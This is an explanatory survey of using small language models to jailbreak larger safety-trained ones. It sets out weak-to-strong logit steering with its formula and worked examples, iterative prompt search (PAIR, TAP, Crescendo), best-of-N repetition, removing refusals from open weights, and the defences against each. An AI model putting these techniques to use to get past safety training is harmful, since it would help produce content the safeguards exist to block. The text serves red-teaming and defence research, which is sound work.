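# Small language models as attack tools against larger safety-trained models

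## What does it mean to attack a large model with a small one?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run very large ones behind chat products and paid interfaces, and train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with phishing. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) that determine what a model writes, so anyone can download, run and alter these models. Many are small enough to run on a single computer, and an attacker can use one to get a far larger model to give help it was trained to refuse. The large model is called the target model, and the small one is called the attacker model if it writes, revises or steers the attack.

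"Small" here means smaller than the target. In the experiment that started this line of research, the smaller of two attackers had 7 billion parameters and the target had 280 billion. Developers of closed models usually don't disclose parameter counts, so researchers often compare the attacker's and target's scores on a general benchmark and call the difference the capability gap.

### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

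A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, the program raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. It then draws one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, which matters when researchers count successful attacks.

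A model's probabilities come from its training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine its behaviour, and most safety training happens at this stage. People rate the model's outputs, and further training makes highly rated outputs, including refusals of harmful requests, more likely. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them, which is called adversarial training.

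Early evidence suggests that training on human feedback makes models harder to attack, and that it works better on bigger models. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend.

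But teaching a model to refuse is different from making it ignorant. Whatever it learned in pre-training is mostly still there, and safety training has only made the model unlikely to hand it over. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes the model give help its safety training forbids. (Usually it is a cleverly worded prompt, but an attacker who can interfere with the choice of tokens may not need one.)

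In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. For example, an assistant summarising a person's inbox might open an email containing a command to forward the rest of the mail. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any input designed to get round a model's safeguards, so their figures may cover more than hidden instructions.

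### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the target's weights and can inspect or change every step of the calculation. An attacker who gets only the token probabilities can't see inside the model, but can see, for each word, how close the target came to choosing a different one. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the reply.

Users of closed commercial models normally have black-box access. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) adopt it in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a Scale AI study, as the set-up that best represents how the public uses these models. A provider can give more access by returning some token probabilities or by letting customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers. It can also restrict access. Many products pair the model with safeguard classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs and block harmful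 ones, and users may find it hard to tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the exchange.

Access largely decides what a small model is good for. It has four main uses:

- Steering: the small model runs beside the target and its probabilities tilt the target's choice of each next token, which requires the target's weights or at least its token probabilities.
- Searching for prompts: the attacker model writes a prompt, takes in the target's reply, revises the prompt and tries again, all with nothing more than black-box access.
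- Specialising: the attacker trains the small model on the job of attacking, so that it writes strong prompts without being a strong model in general.
- Standing in: the small model serves as a surrogate, on which the attacker develops an attack with full white-box access before trying it on the closed target, in the hope that it will transfer.

### Why use a small model, and why bother with the large one?

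Hardware is the most obvious reason the difference in size matters. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on one good consumer graphics card. A model with 280 billion parameters at the same precision takes up 560 gigabytes and needs a rack of specialised chips.

Privacy probably matters more. The provider of a closed model can log every request and shut down an account used for repeated prohibited requests, but no provider can do this when an attacker runs a downloaded model at home. The attacker can draft and discard ten thousand prompts there, and the target's provider sees only the ones the attacker sends.

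Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that safety-trained models typically refuse to help attack other models, so earlier researchers mostly picked attackers with little safety training. This obstacle is minor for a small model with open weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Panfilov and colleagues did so for 22 models before testing them as attackers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to powerful models, reviews several such results and calls the safety behaviour of open models shallow and easy to reverse. The developer cannot fix the problem after release, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

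Large models can also be used as attackers. Kritz and colleagues got several of the strongest closed models of the time to act as attackers, which they did very well. But the provider of a closed model can monitor how someone uses it, and in the experiments the models sometimes went back to refusing.

Anyone can strip the refusals from a small open model, but attackers still have reason to target a large closed one because it is more capable. The small model will answer anything, but it lacks much of the large model's knowledge and skill, and a wrong answer to a harmful question is not much use to the person asking. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which weaker models often failed to produce harmful output because they weren't capable enough.

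This argument is weaker when the attacker can run one of the best open-weight models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these trail the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so an attacker could remove the safety training from one of them instead of jailbreaking a closed model. But the best open models are too large for a home graphics card, and the models that do fit are much further behind the frontier than that lag suggests. Prompt injection doesn't depend on the argument at all, because the attacker wants the target's ability to read a victim's mail or act on a victim's account, which a model on the attacker's own computer doesn't have.

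### Where the idea came from

The technique began as a way to help developers test their models. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Developers wanted to find such failures before the public did, a practice known as red-teaming, but people had to write the test questions by hand, which was slow and expensive.

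*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), work done mostly at DeepMind, automated the search for a chatbot's offensive replies. One model generated test questions, the target answered them, and a classifier (now called a judge) picked out the offensive answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. It gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the half a million generated questions, or 3.7%.

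The main experiments used Gopher itself as the attacker, but an appendix tests a smaller one. Questions from a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, one fortieth of the size, drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time. When the researchers gave the small model its earlier successes as examples, the best variant reached 13.4%, slightly above the 11.7% for questions written by paid human adversaries. This shows that a small model can write questions that draw offensive replies from a much larger one. However, the target chatbot had no safety training in the modern sense and relied on a hand-written prompt placed before each conversation to keep it polite, so the result doesn't show how well a small model would do against a target trained to resist.

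Perez and colleagues recognized immediately that outsiders could use the same tool against commercial models, automatically and at scale. An outsider needs only one successful attack, while the developer has to defend against all of them, and an attack that works on one model often works on another. But they noted that the developer has full access to the model and its training data, isn't slowed by rate limits, and can test the model first and fix the problems it finds. Open-weight models have since reduced some of that advantage. Rate limits still restrict how many prompts outsiders can send to the target, but not how many they can write.

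### How to read an attack success rate

Researchers in this field report nearly every result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. They run the attack on each request in a benchmark, which is a fixed list of harmful requests, and a judge (a person, a model or a simple program) decides which replies count as successes. Many studies allow several attempts per request. ASR@k is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

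The number of attempts, k, can matter more than the attack. If each attempt on a request has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts works is 98%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a well-known rival. The study used the best of 392 replies to each request for its own method but a single reply for the rival, so the two rates give almost no evidence about which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Another team had reported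 31% for the same model and requests with one reply each. The judges were not identical, but a gap that wide comes mostly from the repeated attempts.

An ASR for a single try can't be converted afterwards into an ASR for several tries, or vice versa. Suppose one target has an independent 20% chance of complying with any request on each try, while another always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. Both have an ASR of 20% on a single try, but after ten tries the first has an ASR of about 89% and the second is still at 20%.

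The right number of attempts to count, k, depends on who is attacking. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half of the time when they have ten attempts. That is alarming if attackers can keep trying, but less so if the provider closes the account after the third attempt. Panfilov and colleagues use ASR@25 and count a success if any of the 25 replies was harmful, whether or not the attacker model would have recognised the success.

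Benchmarks differ as well, and some of their requests are not harmful. The 160 requests above include questions about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work and how to get on with adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests under "political activities". Answering a harmless request is not a failure, but it still raises the model's ASR.

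The judge is the hardest part to check. Kritz and colleagues first let their attacker models assess their own success and found many false positives, so they added an outside judge, and then a second one for the final figures. Even an outside judge can mislead if it errs differently on different targets. Suppose attacks succeed half of the time against each of two models, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from either. On the first model, it flags 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures, for a measured ASR of 60%. On the second, it flags 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures, for a measured ASR of 46%. The models are equally safe, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

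## How can a small model steer a large one while it writes?

The attacker can give the target model a harmful request without rewording it. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and these heavily favour a refusal. Before the program draws that token, the attacker adjusts the probabilities using a small model that answers any request, then repeats this for every later token.

In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a small model can override the safety training of a model ten times its size by steering it while it writes. They first posted the paper in January 2024 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their main targets were Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023, so the headline results are now dated.

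### The arithmetic

The attack uses two small models, which are twins except that one still has its safety training and the other has lost it. The unsafe twin alone wouldn't do, because its probabilities mix its willingness to answer with a small model's poor ideas about what to say. Dividing them by the safe twin's probabilities cancels much of what the two have in common and leaves mostly the willingness. For every token in the vocabulary, the attack computes

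new probability = (1/Z) × P(target) × [P(unsafe small) / P(safe small)]^α

All three models receive the same request and the same partial answer. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly the small models affect the result. At 0 they have no effect, at 1 their ratio is applied unchanged, and above 1 its effect is amplified.

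Suppose there are only two possible openings, "refuse" and "answer":

| | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Safe small model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe small model | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Ratio, unsafe to safe | 0.021 | 19.6 |
| Target × ratio | 0.021 | 0.196 |
| New probability, α = 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| New probability, α = 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

The small pair multiplies the odds of answering by 19.6/0.021, or about 931. Odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 9 to 1, so the chance of an answer rises from 1% to about 90%. With α at 1.5, the multiplier is 931^1.5, or about 28,400, and the odds become 287 to 1.

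Steering is still harder when the target is less likely to answer on its own. If the target gave "answer" a probability of only 1 in 10,000, the same small pair would raise it to about 9% with α at 1, and to 74% with α at 1.5.

Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so the formula is often written as the target's logit plus α times the difference between the small models' logits. That form was already known from DExperts, a 2021 method for making generated text less toxic. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used it to customise large models without retraining them. The paper started with the raw 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had only been through pre-training, and added the difference in logits between the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its raw version. This closed 88% of the gap between the raw large model and Meta's chat version of it,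 averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. On a test that invites hateful text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 67.4% to zero.

So the same arithmetic can lend a large model safety training it never had. Zhao and colleagues ran it in the other direction.

### Why the opening matters so much

The small models' influence weakens after the first few tokens of an answer, because from then on their probabilities are mostly similar. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It sums P × ln(P/Q) over all the possible next tokens, where P and Q are the two models' probabilities for each token. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and about 3.5 for the two small models in the table. If, later in the answer, the choice is between two ordinary words, and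 the safe small model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 while the unsafe one gives them 0.58 and 0.42, the divergence is below 0.001.

The divergence between the safe and unsafe versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged over 500 samples, started high on harmful questions and fell as the answer went on. The two versions also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and this overlap grew as the answer got longer.

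When the small models assign similar probabilities to a word, their ratio is close to 1 and the formula barely changes the target's probability for it. For the two ordinary words above, a target that starts with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 ends up with 0.89 and 0.11. The small model therefore mainly affects whether the target answers, and most of the answer's content still comes from the target.

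Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named the underlying weakness "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* ("alignment" here means safety training). They gave 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and it opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. Opening with a refusal phrase prevented most harmful replies even in the raw version of the model, which had no safety training. The raw model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers made its replies begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Conversely, the chat models they tested almost never gave a harmful reply when they wrote it from the beginning, but did so more than half of the time when the reply already contained enough of a harmful answer.

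One explanation is that refusal training rarely covers replies that have already started to give a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't write ones that give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Later in training, the developer scores the model's own replies. By then the model almost always opens with a refusal, so it rarely produces the harmful continuation that the scoring would penalise.

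*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why the formula works, treating the small models as forecasters. If the unsafe model is right on average about what the target would have written before safety training, and the safe one is right on average about what the target writes now, then the formula with α at 1 has the best guaranteed improvement of any way to combine the three models. This holds when error is measured by cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token). The guaranteed improvement equals the divergence between the two small models, so it is large at the opening and small afterwards. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly, but Lu and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the forecasts get worse.

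Lu and colleagues tested whether the large model supplies the content of the steered answers. They used maths problems because few people can check whether harmful answers are correct. Other researchers had trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse maths questions, and Lu and colleagues steered it with two 8-billion-parameter models, one that answers such questions and one that refuses them. On competition problems of medium difficulty, the small answering model alone got 37% right, the original large model, without the refusal training, got 52%, and the steered large model got 56%. On the hardest problems, the figures were 10%, 22% and 26%. Each set had only 300 problems, so the steered model's lead over the original large model is probably noise, but its lead over the small model is too large to be noise.

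This is good evidence that steering recovers the large model's own ability, but weaker evidence about whether it can break real safety training, because the refusals here came from light fine-tuning on a single subject.

### Results on Llama 2

Zhao and colleagues removed the safety training from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers, and kept an untouched copy as the safe model. They tested the attack mainly on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. The 70-billion-parameter chat model complied with 0.2% of the requests without steering and 99.2% with it. The best other attack in their comparison, which searched for favourable sampling settings, reached 80.3%.

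However, the unsafe small model already complied with 96.5% of the requests on its own. An attack success rate near 100% mostly shows that the large model became about as compliant as the small one, which helps an attacker only if the large model's answers are better. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the large model's answers more harmful, averaging 4.07 against 3.47 for the small model's, and a second automatic judge agreed. The two models' answers shared little wording, so the large model wasn't just copying. But a harmfulness score doesn't measure whether instructions would work, and the maths experiment is better evidence on that question.

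The paper also reports success rates above 99% for five targets from several model families, but only the two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, were a real test of the method. The other three already complied with most AdvBench requests without any attack: InternLM 20B with 92.1%, Vicuna 13B with 85.0% and Baichuan2 13B with 67.7%.

The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model still succeeded on 74.0% of AdvBench when it used small models cut down from the 7-billion Llama 2 to 1.3 billion parameters. A pair of these smaller models adds 3.7% to the computation needed to run the target, compared with about 20% for a pair of 7-billion models.

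Removing the small model's safety training mattered more than its size. An attacker could skip that step by using the raw pre-trained model as the unsafe twin, since developers often publish it. Zhao and colleagues got 35.7% this way against the 70-billion-parameter model. They call the result high, but several simpler attacks in their comparison did better. One likely reason is that a raw model has been trained to continue text but not to answer requests. Qi and colleagues' figure of 68.6% for the raw 7-billion-parameter model also suggests that a model without safety training is less likely to refuse but doesn't reliably comply.

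### Newer models

At least two teams have since run the attack on models from 2025, and the original formula did much worse. Lu and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Their small pair was the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family and an unrestricted copy of it. The original formula's success rate stayed below 30% on two benchmarks of harmful requests. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) compared the original formula with a newer method on Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The original had a success rate of 45.0%, and the newer method 54.5%.

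These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 99.2% because the benchmarks and judges differ, so the whole drop can't be attributed to progress in safety training.

Lu and colleagues attribute at least part of the failure to the formula's division by the safe small model's probability. For most tokens in a large vocabulary, that probability is tiny and not very accurate. If the safe model assigns a token a probability of one in a million and the unsafe model assigns it one in ten thousand, the formula multiplies the target's probability for that token by 100, even though both small models rate the token as very unlikely and the difference may be noise. Enough boosts of this kind can ruin the text.

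A revised rule that is less sensitive to this noise did jailbreak gpt-oss-120b. Its attack success rate reached that of the unrestricted 20-billion-parameter model alone, while every other variant tested stayed below 30%. It also performed well against Llama-3.3-70B, a more conventional model from late 2024. All of this ran on a server with a single workstation graphics card.

The newer safety training stopped the 2024 version of the attack, but the underlying method still works. We should expect its attack success rate to roughly match the small model's at best, since the tendency to comply comes from the small model.

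Shallow safety training also persists. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models the beginning of a harmful answer and tested whether they still refused. After a short opening, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's closed model from 2025, kept refusing after longer openings, but it also refused much less often once the harmful text was long enough.

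### Who would need this attack?

The formula requires the target's token probabilities at every step, which so far has required access to its weights. Zhao and colleagues tested only open-weight models and describe the attack on closed ones as "theoretically feasible but unverified". The three models also have to share a vocabulary, because the formula compares them token by token. This is a minor obstacle when a developer releases a model family in several sizes, as Meta and OpenAI have done.

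Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training directly. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, a few training steps on harmful examples raised the attack success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 1.5% to 87.9%. Other attacks need neither training nor a second model. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that dictating the start of a reply works consistently against all major current open-weight models. Some developers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report that well-known attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against these models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

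Zhao and colleagues reply that fine-tuning a very large model takes far more computing resources than running it. Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning also has to store a correction for every weight and a record of earlier corrections, which can multiply the memory needed several times. An attacker who steers the large model has to fine-tune only the small one. Steering doesn't seem to make the attack less effective either. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it had an ASR of 99.4%, compared with 93.7% for direct fine-tuning.

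This is a fair argument for the largest open models, but it has weakened. Lighter fine-tuning methods, which adjust a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, need much less memory. The 70-billion-parameter model that refused maths was made that way. Altered copies also circulate, so only one person has to pay for the fine-tuning. The small unrestricted models in Lu and colleagues' jailbreak tests, for example, were ready-made downloads. Steering is therefore the natural choice mainly for someone who can run a huge open model but can't afford to fine-tune it or find an altered copy, and there can't be many such people. The method has mattered more because it showed that a large model's refusals depend on a few tokens, and because it gave companies a reason to be careful about what their interfaces return.

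### Defences

An attacker who downloads a model controls the software that runs around it and can switch off any monitor. That leaves only the defences inside the weights, which further fine-tuning may also remove. A company that runs the model on its own servers has more ways to defend it.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a defence of the first kind. They took 200 harmful requests with harmful answers and used gradient ascent, the reverse of ordinary training, to adjust the model's weights so that those answers became less likely. The defence barely affected the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's scores on maths and truthfulness tests. In their introduction, they say that it cuts attack success by 20%, but in their results they report a drop of only 5 to 10% for weak-to-strong jailbreaking, and 20 to 40% for the rival attack that varies sampling settings. Since steering had succeeded 99.4% of the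 time on this model, it would still succeed roughly nine times out of ten.

Another approach is to extend safety training beyond the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training schedule with a similar effect. Averaged over three models, the schedule suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of a harmful answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. This helps against attacks that control only the opening.

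Deeper safety training may help less against steering, which recomputes the ratio at every token. If the developer also gives this training to the small model in the family, its safe and unsafe versions will differ deep into the answer too, and the formula will keep correcting for the difference. Nobody seems to have tested this, but results from a related attack hint at it. That attack forces an agreeable opening and then suppresses words of refusal throughout the answer. It succeeded 92.6% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and still succeeded 59.4% of the time after Qi and colleagues' deeper training.

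Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), who ran that test, concluded in *Strategic Deflection* that refusing is the wrong behaviour to teach, because an attacker who controls the token choice can always suppress a refusal. They trained models to sound cooperative while answering a related but harmless question. Asked how to steal from a museum, for example, the model explains how museums protect their collections. Against the same attack, this training cut the ASR to 34.9% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 89.3% to 8.5% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and from 94.7% to 13.1% on Mistral 7B, while scores on general tests hardly changed. The result depends heavily on the training method. With a closely related method, the Llama 3.2 model's ASR was still 72.6%.

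Rachidy and colleagues didn't test deflection against steering by a small model, and the outcome is hard to predict. The defence might do well, because a deflecting answer differs from a harmful one after the opening, where the small models have least influence. But the attack they used relies on a fixed list of refusal words, whereas an unsafe small model can also shift the output towards harmful content, and the attacker can strengthen that shift by raising α.

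Monitoring the token scores during generation is an option for a company that runs the model itself. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compare the scores of words that typically signal compliance with those of words that signal refusal, and stop the answer if the pattern in the first five tokens looks like that of a successful jailbreak. Across four small open models and three kinds of prompt attack, this cut the overall ASR from 39.6% to 13.1%. The average conceals a split. The rule worked well in most cases against two of the attacks and made no difference at all to the third, which builds up over several turns of conversation. It raised no false alarms on plain harmless questions, but it stopped 46% of harmless requests that the researchers had put into the format of an attack. (A variant with an extra check brought this down to 12.6%.)

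Zhang and colleagues check a model's answer partway through by inserting again the marker that opens the model's turn. They observe that safety training ties refusal to this marker, so repeating it in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. A faster version reads the model's internal state at the marker and stops the answer if that state resembles those seen during harmful answers. This version refused nearly 100% of the time on the open models tested, even far into a harmful answer, and raised few false alarms on ordinary tasks.

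Neither team tested its monitor against steering, and Park and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that tamper with the token scores. In principle, a provider should find steering easy to spot, because the target's own scores would strongly favour a refusal that doesn't appear in the text. A safeguard classifier that reads the finished text doesn't depend on the token scores.

The simplest defence is to withhold the token probabilities. Without them, the attacker has nothing to multiply and has to go back to writing prompts. Giving out only a few is safer than giving out all of them, but it doesn't fully prevent steering. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, when they could see only its five most likely tokens at each step. They were updating its knowledge of recent events, which is harmless and much easier than overturning a refusal, because the top five tokens of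 a model that firmly refuses may include none that would begin an answer. Zhao and colleagues also point to published techniques for recovering hidden probabilities, so withholding them would make the attack slower and more expensive but not impossible.

Withholding token probabilities can also block legitimate uses. Liu and colleagues see sharing them as a way for companies to let customers adapt a model without handing over its weights. Withholding them also hinders outside auditors, because Park and colleagues' method needs the scores of specific words, and they found that even a list of the 20 most likely tokens at each step was not enough.

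## How does an attacker model find a working prompt by trial and error?

An attacker can search for a working prompt by sending prompts and reading the replies, without seeing the target's token probabilities. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to draw out a particular harmful answer, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and score as input and writes a new prompt. The loop stops when a reply is scored as a success or the attempts run out.

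Neither model's weights change during the attack, so the attacker model can improve only by reading a longer record of failures. It isn't clear how much a small model gains from that record, because asking again many times also works surprisingly well.

### Lines, trees and conversations

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which later studies still use for comparison. PAIR revises a prompt repeatedly and runs several of these lines of revision in parallel. The attacker model sees the whole history of its own line, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, with no record of having just refused another version of the same request.

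TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which Mehrotra and colleagues published later in 2023, has the attacker model write several revisions of a prompt, each forming a separate branch. A judge discards any revisions that have drifted from the original request before the target sees them. After the target replies to the rest, only the best-scoring branches continue.

Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published in 2024, starts with harmless questions and approaches the forbidden subject over several turns. The target's input contains all the earlier turns, including its own replies, and no single message has to state the whole request.

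PAIR attracted attention for its original results, which are now dated. Chao and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests, with at most 90 queries for each, using Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna 13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. A successful attack on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average, whereas an earlier method that altered prompts token by token needed around 256,000 queries per request. PAIR mostly failed against the models with the heaviest safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 3% against an early Claude model and none against its successor.

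The attacker didn't have to be large. A 13-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 78% of the requests against Vicuna, while GPT-3.5, a much bigger model, succeeded on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it, and that open models were easier to keep to the required output format.

Panfilov and colleagues later compared the methods using the same number of queries for each. PAIR and TAP did better than Crescendo overall, but Crescendo did slightly better on the more robust targets. The researchers attributed Crescendo's strong original results to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

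### How far does plain repetition get?

The natural baseline for all these methods uses no attacker model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took a harmful request, made random typographical changes such as capitalizing letters, and sent new variants until one got a harmful reply. They didn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose later variants. They tested 159 requests and checked by hand every reply that the automatic judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 variants per request and on 78% with 10,000. With 10,000 variants, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o.

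Some growth of this kind is just arithmetic: with an independent 5% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would succeed 81% of the time.

Real success rates climb more slowly than this, because some requests are much harder than others. If all 159 requests had been equally hard, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and more than 99% of the requests would have succeeded by the thousandth. In fact 22% were still holding out after 10,000. An invented set of 100 requests, with an average chance of 5% on the first attempt, shows how this happens:

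| Requests | Chance per attempt | Expected successes after 1 attempt | After 32 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | 20% | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 medium | 3% | 0.9 | 19 | 30 |
| 50 hard | 0.2% | 0.1 | 3 | 43 |
| All 100 | 5% on average | 5 | 42 | 93 |

Most of the early successes come from the easy requests. These soon run out, and further progress depends on the hard ones. After 32 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 42% of the requests, about half of the 81% expected if all were equally hard.

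Hughes and colleagues found that the growth roughly follows a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side is zero when every request has succeeded. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using natural logarithms, it falls from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves it. If the trend continued, 100,000 attempts would bring the success rate to about 88%. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final rates, at up to 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

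A spread of difficulties among requests can produce such a power law by itself. If the share of requests with a per-attempt chance below p shrinks in proportion to p^b as p gets small, the share still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly like N^(−b). So the power law needn't reflect anything special about how models refuse. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean, and attributes the faster growth others have seen at very large N to the limited size of the benchmarks. With a limited number of requests, only the few hardest eventually remain, and their fixed per-attempt chances then determine how the curve continues. Forecasts far beyond the tested range are therefore unreliable.

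The formulas also assume that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that they can differ only through randomness in the prompt or in the target and its defences. If both are fixed, 10,000 attempts will all produce the same reply. The paper recommends counting the distinct replies, which is easy to do.

Hughes and colleagues tested random changes to the prompt on three leading models. After 500 attempts on text requests, the success rates were 3.5 to 22 times as high as when the researchers sent the same text over and over. But the successful variants worked only about 20% of the time when sent again, which suggests that the random changes mostly gave the attacker more chances to succeed by luck.

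Better prompts reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. When Hughes and colleagues combined random variation with another published jailbreak technique, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. An attacker model is useful if it can write prompts that are more likely to work than random variants, and improve them when they fail.

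### Does the attacker model learn from its failures?

PAIR's results suggest that it learns only a little from earlier attempts. Most successes came at the first or second query in a line of attempts, and longer lines brought diminishing returns. Very long lines did worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Many short lines worked better than a few long ones, so PAIR was closer to repeated sampling than its full name, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, implies.

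Much of the attacker model's skill came from the people who wrote its instructions. When Chao and colleagues removed the worked examples from those instructions, the success rate against Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. When they instead removed the step in which the attacker model assesses its own progress, the rate fell to 87%.

Stronger attackers seem to improve more after failed attempts. Kritz and colleagues had large closed models plan an attack, converse with the target and then review what went wrong, keeping all earlier failures in context for the next cycle. None of the attackers produced a useful attack on GPT-4o in the first cycle. They succeeded in later cycles, and reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, succeeded sooner. Gains beyond ten cycles were small. The highest success rates were 97.5% against GPT-4o and 60.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which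 was more robust. For these rates, attackers had up to ten cycles with each of nine strategies, eight of which came from experienced human red-teamers.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between writing attacks independently and revising them in response to the target. The paper is mainly about a specially trained attacker, but it first tested an ordinary one that had only been given instructions. In one condition, this attacker wrote N separate attacks without seeing any results. In the other, it queried the target N times in sequence and could revise after each reply. The target was a GPT-5-series model, and the goal was to make it break an instruction from its developer. Both approaches improved with more queries, but revision succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and its lead grew as queries increased.

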